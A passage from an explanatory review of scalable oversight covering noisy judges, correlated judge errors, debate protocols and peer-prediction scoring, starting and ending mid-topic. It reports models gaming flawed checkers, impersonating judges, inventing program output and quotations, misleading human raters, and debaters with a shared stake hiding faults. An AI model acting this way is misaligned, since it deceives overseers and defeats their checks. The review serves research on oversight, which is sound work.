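The two experiments also differed in which errors did more harm. In the Python experiment it was passing bad answers, and in the maths experiment it was failing good ones. Rad and colleagues' formula may explain the difference. When *J* is 0.3 and only 13% of answers are good, *J*/σ is 1.55 if all the judge's errors are failed good answers and 0.68 if they are all passed bad ones. When 80% of answers are good, the figures are 0.70 and 1.26. Failing good answers therefore does less damage than passing bad ones on hard problems and more on easy ones, and school maths is probably the easier task.

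El Mansouri and colleagues apply Liu and colleagues' correction to this kind of training, but standard GRPO cancels it, because normalising the rewards undoes any shift or positive rescaling. They therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with perfect verdicts, or don't divide at all. Without that division, the correction only multiplies the reward signal by 1/*J*, which restores its strength relative to the penalty for drifting.

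With random errors and a *J* of 0.7, the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 69.4% to 71.2%, while perfect verdicts gave 74.3%. With a *J* of 0.1, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%. With real reward models, the gains were at most 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in programming. The overseer also needs labelled answers to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when *J* is 0.3, about 9,700 good and 9,700 bad answers are enough to estimate it to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. When *J* is 0.1, about 88,000 of each are enough.

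The threshold at zero is less reliable for other models. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on competition maths when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were wrong, although *J* was still 0.4.

Some models improve even when *J* is zero. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so the gain must come from something already in the model or from the training algorithm. Memorisation may explain the gain, since the model could complete 54.6% of the test problems from only the first 60% of each. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled. Models from other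 families improved little or got worse.

### How training changes the check table

*J* averages over the bad answers the model currently writes, and training can change which ones it writes. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers, 20% of ordinary bad answers and 95% of bad answers in a certain confident style. If 2% of the bad answers have this style at first, the judge passes 21.5% of all bad answers and *J* is 0.685. But bad answers in the confident style pass more often than good ones, so training favours them over everything else. Once they have replaced the ordinary bad answers, *J* falls to −0.05.

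Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced such effects deliberately. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals, using an exact checker with specific flaws added. Random errors, and a flaw that rejected correct answers in a common format, slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. An even harsher checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

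Flaws that let wrong answers pass did more damage. One checker passed anything that contained the word "Certainly", and another anything that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw. The models also learned what to write around each word. After "Certainly", they mostly continued with sound arithmetic. To get "python" into an answer, they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

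A third checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps it was passing nearly every wrong answer, so *J* was almost zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. This checker passed fewer wrong answers at first, so it started with a better *J*, but the models trained on it ended up less accurate. An overseer would therefore have picked the worse checker by comparing *J* at the start of training.

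Ordinary judges also have flaws that models can find. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge swayed by phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Not every flaw leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a real set of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. This raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. But accuracy on new problems hardly changed, which is expected when *J* is positive and the model doesn't learn to exploit the errors.

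A judge can also miss more errors when it grades a stronger model, even if it has no flaw for the model to exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier with no answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its *J* for the strong model was therefore at most 0.17, even if it passed every right answer.

Convincing wrong answers can mislead human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

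Gupta and Joshi describe a similar trend with a weak model judge that marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges who compared whole answers without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the list left out things that mattered.

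When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at every tenth training step, the models that would have stalled recovered most of their accuracy. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases, the models kept the habit that fooled the flawed checker and learned to combine it with correct answers. Li and colleagues retrained their judge on the tricks that models had found, which reduced the average number of wrongly passed answers per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

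### Does a second judge help?

If no opposing model is used to point out flaws to the judge, the obvious remedy is to add more judges. Judges aren't rewarded for their verdicts here, unlike models scored against each other's reports. A second judge adds columns to the check table because the overseer can now see whether both judges give a pass, both give a fail, or only one gives a pass. The extra columns stay empty if the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict.

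Suppose the overseer accepts an answer only if both judges pass it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when two judges both accept something false. If the judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, its rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two judges each pass every good answer and 20% of bad ones, each has a *J* of 0.8 alone. When their errors are independent, both judges pass only 4% of bad answers, so requiring both to pass an answer raises *J* to 0.96. When the correlation between their errors is 0.4, both pass 10.4% of bad answers and *J* is 0.896. When the correlation is 1, both pass 20% and *J* stays at 0.8.

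Different language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so better judges may also be less independent of the models they grade.

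Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. A strong model graded by a weak judge can therefore lose reward for correct answers the judge doesn't know.

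Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, on three sets of 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. On the main set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, which for *k* judges with average correlation *r* is

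*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates gave about 94%. On the other two sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

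Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the right answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which they disagreed. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Such items matter most in training, because a model rewarded for passing the whole panel has an incentive to produce more answers like them.

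Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared each of two decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no text, with three inexpensive language models. The comparison covered 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks and used human ratings as the standard. When the first decision model was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

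An overseer can use a decision model for easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. Even with the best possible cutoff for uncertainty, these combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. They save money, though, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run as a decision model.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing judges from different model families helps. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and compared 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

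Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more than diversity. If two judges each pass 25% of bad answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both pass the same bad answer 13.0% of the time. This false agreement falls to 11.1% if the correlation drops to 0.26, and to 9.8% if each judge instead passes only 20% of bad answers. The probes had less false agreement than the models' written verdicts (9.1% against 13.3%) because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

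An overseer can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key by asking judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted in writing were false, and contradictions of this kind alone showed that at least 11% were. For the remaining false claims, both judges rejected the true opposite, so an overseer without an answer key could not tell these cases from ones where both judges were right.

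## Debate between two models

When every judge on a panel overlooks the same mistake, adding another judge rarely helps. A debate instead adds a second model, which wins if the judge rejects the first model's answer and so has an incentive to show her where the mistake is. She then has to understand only the disputed step rather than the whole answer.

### One disputed step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. A model submits a change to a program that is too large for a human judge to read. Its opponent claims one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model defends the function by tracing it line by line, and the opponent disputes a single line, which calls a library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version.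 The judge can settle this last dispute by looking up the version number.

Suppose the argument that some code is safe has 1,000 steps, and that exactly one of them is false if the code is faulty. The judge has time to examine one step and judges it correctly 95% of the time. The table shows how often she passes the code. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Knowledge state | Judge picks a step at random | Opponent picks the step |
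|---|---|---|
| Code is safe | 95% | 95% |
| Code is faulty | 94.91% | 5% |
| *J* (difference in pass rates) | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

The judge is no more skilled in the second column than in the first, but the smallest top reward that can support a one-point margin falls from about 1,100 to about 1.1. If the opponent finds the false step only with probability *d*, and otherwise disputes a sound one, *J* is about 0.9 × *d*. Debate therefore works only if the opponent can find the false step and the judge can recognise it.

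### What the original theory promises

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum debate game. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then picks the winner. After training, the overseer can use a model's answers without running the debate.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a model claims 78,499. It must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to its total, so at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong one, and the model has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has then done some arithmetic and tested one number for primality instead of a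 million. If the model reports every count correctly, the opponent cannot win.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version. Their judge is limited to calculations that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With optimal play and polynomially many statements, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one model's answer with no opponent can settle only problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that she can check quickly.

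The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. With real judges and models, the proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested by experiment in each setting.

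In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels that the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because refuting a lie may take far more computation than telling it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the debaters must then write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge, which gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

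### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest model can make an argument whose flaw nobody can find, including the model itself. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, using prime numbers as an example. If a number is the product of two enormous primes, a quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors.

The model falsely claims that a composite number is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but the opponent can only guess which. Each time the opponent picks an interval, the model divides it again. At the end, the judge almost certainly sees a candidate that doesn't divide the number, which is also what she would see if the number were prime. In terms of the earlier example, *d* and *J* are both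 practically zero.

The opponent could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Whether the judge always accepts this objection or never does, she treats sound and unsound arguments alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol in which one model, the *prover*, makes the argument. Its opponent, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

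1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave to its answer.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few subclaims. The estimator says how likely each is to be true, and how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, compared with what the new probabilities imply. If it names the right direction, it gains the size of the gap. If it names the wrong one, it loses that amount. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
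4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim directly, and the prover bets in the same way on the gap between her verdict and the estimator's probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can report that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. If it then bets that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims and a human checks it, the prover has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The estimator loses nothing by failing to locate the flaw, because the prover can't locate it either.

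A dishonest estimator could use the same defence against a sound argument. Suppose an honest prover gives a proof with 1,000 steps, all correct and all necessary. The estimator says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. The proof then appears to fail, but the prover can gain only 0.001 by challenging any one step.

The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to changes in their subclaims. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ*ε. For the proof with 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug support it, in a case where two-thirds do. Reversing that majority requires changing a quarter of the supporting studies, so *ρ* is 4.

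The prover must also know the right answers to its own subclaims. If both conditions hold and there are *k* levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect at least 1/*ρ*^(*k*+1) points against any estimator. Payoffs grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so the prover gains more from catching a dishonest estimator than it lost in earlier rounds. A useful training signal requires roughly *ρ*^*k* debates, which is 64 for *ρ* = 4 and three levels. In an ordinary debate with three levels and ten subclaims at each level, an opponent who has to guess would find the flaw once in 1,000 debates.

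If an argument isn't stable, the prover may lose even when it is right, so the overseer misses some true answers. A dishonest prover still has no reliable way to win, but this guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

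The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with trained models to future work.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. A single adviser can leave out whatever would hurt its case. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a judge thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises her estimate to 40%, and a second brings it back down to 20%. An adviser that earns more the further it moves her estimate will mention only the first fact, but in a debate the opponent gains by mentioning the second.

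Early results were mixed. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where debate's advantage was smaller. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, judges who saw a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone.

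The comparison with debate also depends on how the experimenters set up consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If a judge always believes such an adviser, she is right 50% of the time, so her *J* is zero. A fairer comparison would let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

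To compare results, we can convert accuracy into *J*. If we assume the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, *J* is twice the accuracy minus one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and *J* rose from −0.17 to 0.15. With a single adviser, who had to defend the false statement half the time, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, so *J* was close to zero both times. Weighted voting among several judges had the highest accuracy, 65.3%, with a *J* of 0.31.

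Language models already had more knowledge of these topics, and debate didn't reliably help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (*J* from 0.70 to 0.81), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (*J* from 0.71 to 0.58), although the fall could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The single adviser defended its own answer. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. Elasky and colleagues count both kinds of error, so *J* can be calculated for the table without assuming that the errors are symmetric. The figures are approximate because all three columns use the share of right answers in the debates. Accuracy is in brackets.

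| Debater and judge | Answer only | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 0.29 (78.3%) | 0.35 (80.5%) | 0.62 (87.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.47 (75.8%) | 0.50 (80.8%) | 0.78 (91.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 0.25 (63.0%) | 0.26 (69.7%) | 0.52 (80.7%) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | 0.54 (83.3%) | 0.52 (81.9%) | 0.53 (83.1%) |
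| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.46 (74.9%) | 0.46 (76.4%) | 0.46 (77.6%) |

If the first judge's errors had been symmetric, her 80.5% accuracy with a single adviser would imply a *J* of 0.61. Her actual *J* was only 0.35, because she passed about 61% of wrong answers and failed only 5% of right ones. Debate helped the first three judges mainly by making them pass fewer wrong answers than they did with a single adviser.

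In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

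The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the first judge with a model as strong as the debaters, most of debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared. A second adviser, who wrote and defended a separate answer, didn't close the gap on the programming problems.

### Training models to debate

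These experiments measured how well a judge grades fixed answers, but training can change the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the model earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the other, a critic trained from the same model argued against each solution and earned reward when the judge rejected it.

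Without a critic, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which always has the same sign as *J*, fell too. With a critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the model largely kept its accuracy.

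Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The difference is small, but an overseer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so preventing a later collapse in accuracy is more important.

The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because they earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

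If a critic always objects, the fact that it objected is uninformative. The judge must work out whether each objection is sound, and a weaker judge is worse at this. When Kenton and colleagues limited the judge to short answers with no prior reasoning, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply to the critic made this judge more reliable.

### When does winning require honesty?

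Suppose winning is worth *W* points more than losing, and the judge picks the truthful side with probability *a*. Arguing for the truth then earns *W*(2*a* − 1) more on average than arguing against it. With symmetric errors, this equals *W* × *J*, so the contest rewards lying if *J* is negative. For the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, *J* was 0.15, so winning would have to be worth about 6.6 points more than losing to offset a one-point gain from lying.

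The sign of *J* depends on whether the truth is easier to defend in front of this judge, not on the zero-sum rule. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. They had selected tricks that already worked on at least one language model, so the average trick may have a smaller effect. But if only the dishonest side used them, a shift of this size would be enough to cancel the advantage that honesty had in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

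Proponents of debate reply that the honest side can learn to persuade too, and that a single adviser has the same incentive to mislead but no opponent to expose it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found that selecting debaters only for winning also made the judge more accurate, although it calls this relatively weak evidence that the best debaters would reveal the truth. Kenton and colleagues also find their results encouraging, but expect debaters to end up manipulating the judge unless the rules restrict them.

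Each debater's training goal also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a responder that tries to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case its opponent is always right, so the responder loses whatever it says and has no reason to prefer a good strategy to a bad one. Training it to minimise *regret*, the gap between its losses and the lowest it could have achieved, avoids this problem. The models can also cooperate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, and reports an average accuracy gain of 12.9%.

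According to AISI, it is an open question when debate between models with their own aims fails. The game is zero-sum only in the rewards the overseer controls. Suppose both debaters are copies of one model and each would gain *g* points from the release of faulty code. In the example with 1,000 steps, a critic that points to the false step raises its chance of winning from 5% to 95%, but lowers the chance of release by the same 90 percentage points. It therefore exposes the fault only if *W* is greater than *g*.

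## Models scored against each other's reports

In *peer prediction*, the overseer asks several models the same question separately and uses one model's report to check another's. Nobody has to verify either report, whereas debate needs a judge who can tell which side is right.

Paying two models when their reports agree can reward dishonest reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, using people who rate products. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A displeased buyer concludes that the product is probably bad, but she still thinks the next buyer is 54% likely to be pleased. If a website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will say she was pleased.

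| Buyer's experience | Next buyer pleased | Next buyer displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Displeased | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Their solution is to treat each report as a forecast of the next one and pay the buyer according to a proper scoring rule. A report of "displeased" counts as a forecast that the next buyer will be pleased with probability 0.54. Under the logarithmic rule, a displeased buyer expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.76 if she claims to be pleased. The difference is small, so the website would have to multiply the score by about 15 to outweigh a one-point gain from lying.

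Miller and colleagues require that any two different experiences lead to different expectations about the other rater's report. This condition, which they call *stochastic relevance*, is the same as having distinct rows. When it holds, honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning a rater who expects the others to be honest does worse by lying.

The proof assumes the others are honest. The results from a reviewer or a test don't depend on the model's opinion of it, but a peer chooses what to report, so the check table depends on the peer's strategy. If the next buyer says "pleased" no matter what happens, both rows become (1, 0) and no payment rule can reward honesty.

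### Scoring models that also act

Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to models that act as well as report. A model's type includes its beliefs, aims and abilities. Their separation condition requires any two types of a model to have different beliefs about the other models' types. If this condition holds, then for any plan that assigns models actions they can carry out, the designer can make it an equilibrium for them to report their types honestly and follow the plan.

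For actions within the plan, each model's reward is

Λ × (2*β*(*r*) − Σ*β*²) − *u*.

Here *β* lists the probabilities that the reported type assigns to the other models' possible types, and *β*(*r*) is the entry for what the others actually reported. The last term, *u*, is what the reported type would gain from the actions taken. Any action outside the plan earns minus infinity.

For an honest model, the deduction cancels its gains from the actions, leaving only the score. If a model lies, the designer deducts the gains of the type it claims to be, which is the wrong amount. As with any check that has distinct rows, a large enough multiplier outweighs whatever the model gains from the wrong deduction.

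Their example has two models and a state that is equally likely to be high or low. In the high state, both models have type H. In the low state, one model, chosen at random, has type L and the other has type H. Each model gains a point from taking the high action, but the human wants both to take it only in the high state. A model of type H assigns probability 2/3 to its peer also being H, and a model of type L assigns probability 1 to its peer being H.

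| Report | Score if peer reports H | Score if peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

A model of type H has an expected score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it is honest, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if it claims to be L. A model of type L has an expected score of 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it claims to be H. Honesty is better by 2/9 for both types, which is the squared distance between (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0). Because the high action is worth the same to both types, the deduction cancels any gain from lying, so any positive Λ is enough. Without the deduction, a model of type L would gain a point by claiming to be H, and Λ would have to be at least 4.5.

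The same rewards also support an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. Suppose the first model always reports H and the second always reports L, whatever their types. The first gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. The second gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to H. Neither would gain by switching, and the second earns more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest. The models then always take the low action, which is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave the problem of ruling out such equilibria to future work.

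### A monitor whose lies show up in another model's behaviour

Another of their schemes checks a weak monitor's report against what a stronger model does. The strong model chooses a number. The right number, θ, is between 0 and 1, and only the strong model can observe it. Everyone's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and their own target. The strong model's target is θ + *b* and the monitor's is θ + *w*, where *b* and *w* are their biases. The monitor has access to *b* but not to θ.

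The monitor reports *b*, and the overseer gives the strong model a reward that exactly cancels a bias of that size. If the report is true, the strong model chooses θ. The overseer also permits one number well above the range and one well below it. She sets their rewards so that the strong model picks one of them only when its remaining bias would take its choice past 0 or 1.

Suppose *b* is 0.3, *w* is 0.1 and the upper outlying number is 1.8. An honest monitor has a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. If it reports a bias of 0.2 instead, the strong model chooses θ + 0.1 as long as θ is below 0.9, which gives the monitor zero loss. Above 0.9, the strong model chooses 1.8, which raises the monitor's average loss to about 0.056.

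The overseer needs to know how the strong model will respond to rewards, but she needs only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. An honest monitor that underestimated the bias by 0.1 would also send the strong model to 1.8 a tenth of the time.

### Letting a small model supply the expectations

In both peer-scoring schemes so far, the designer knows what each type expects of its peers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get these expectations from another language model, which they call the expert. For each pair of models, the expert estimates how likely the second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it. The first model's score is

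log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

In one of their illustrations, seeing a model's answer lowered the expert's log-probability for a peer's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the model scored −16.4 for that pair. The log-probability after seeing the model's answer is Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score, and the earlier log-probability subtracted from it doesn't depend on the model's answer. Each model's total is the sum of its scores over all its peers and all the experts.

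The expected score is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. Altering an answer can't increase it. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that if all the models and experts share prior beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

They call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. If the models' and experts' priors come from the same population and don't vary too much, honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group. The group may have to be very large. With four possible answers, bounds of 1 on each of their two measures of variation, a tolerance of 0.1 in the average score and 95% confidence, their formula gives a group of about 1,500 models and as many experts. Their main training experiment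 used four models and one expert.

In that experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.80%. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

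| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 recovery steps | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the loss, though in the two longer runs it was closer to half. It still worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model judge about 50 times the size of the expert. But three of the four copies were honest, so an answer that resembled the majority's was usually honest too.

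Surprisingly, small experts often work better than large ones. Model judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Another test measured how well scores correlated with correctness for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer score | Judge's score |
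|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert has little use for the first model's answer because it can work out the answer itself, while a weak expert has to rely on it. This could explain why scores from a strong expert give the overseer little information, but not why, with the 7B expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones.

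The pattern is not uniform either. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 80.3% of questions when a 0.5B expert scored 7B models, but on only 44.3% when a 3B expert scored the same models. If the overseer passed whichever copy scored higher, *J* would be 0.61 in the first case and −0.11 in the second. The best result, 80.6%, came from a 7B expert scoring 1.5B models. An overseer would therefore have to test experts on questions with known answers, as they recommend.

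The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge.

### A score based on the determinant

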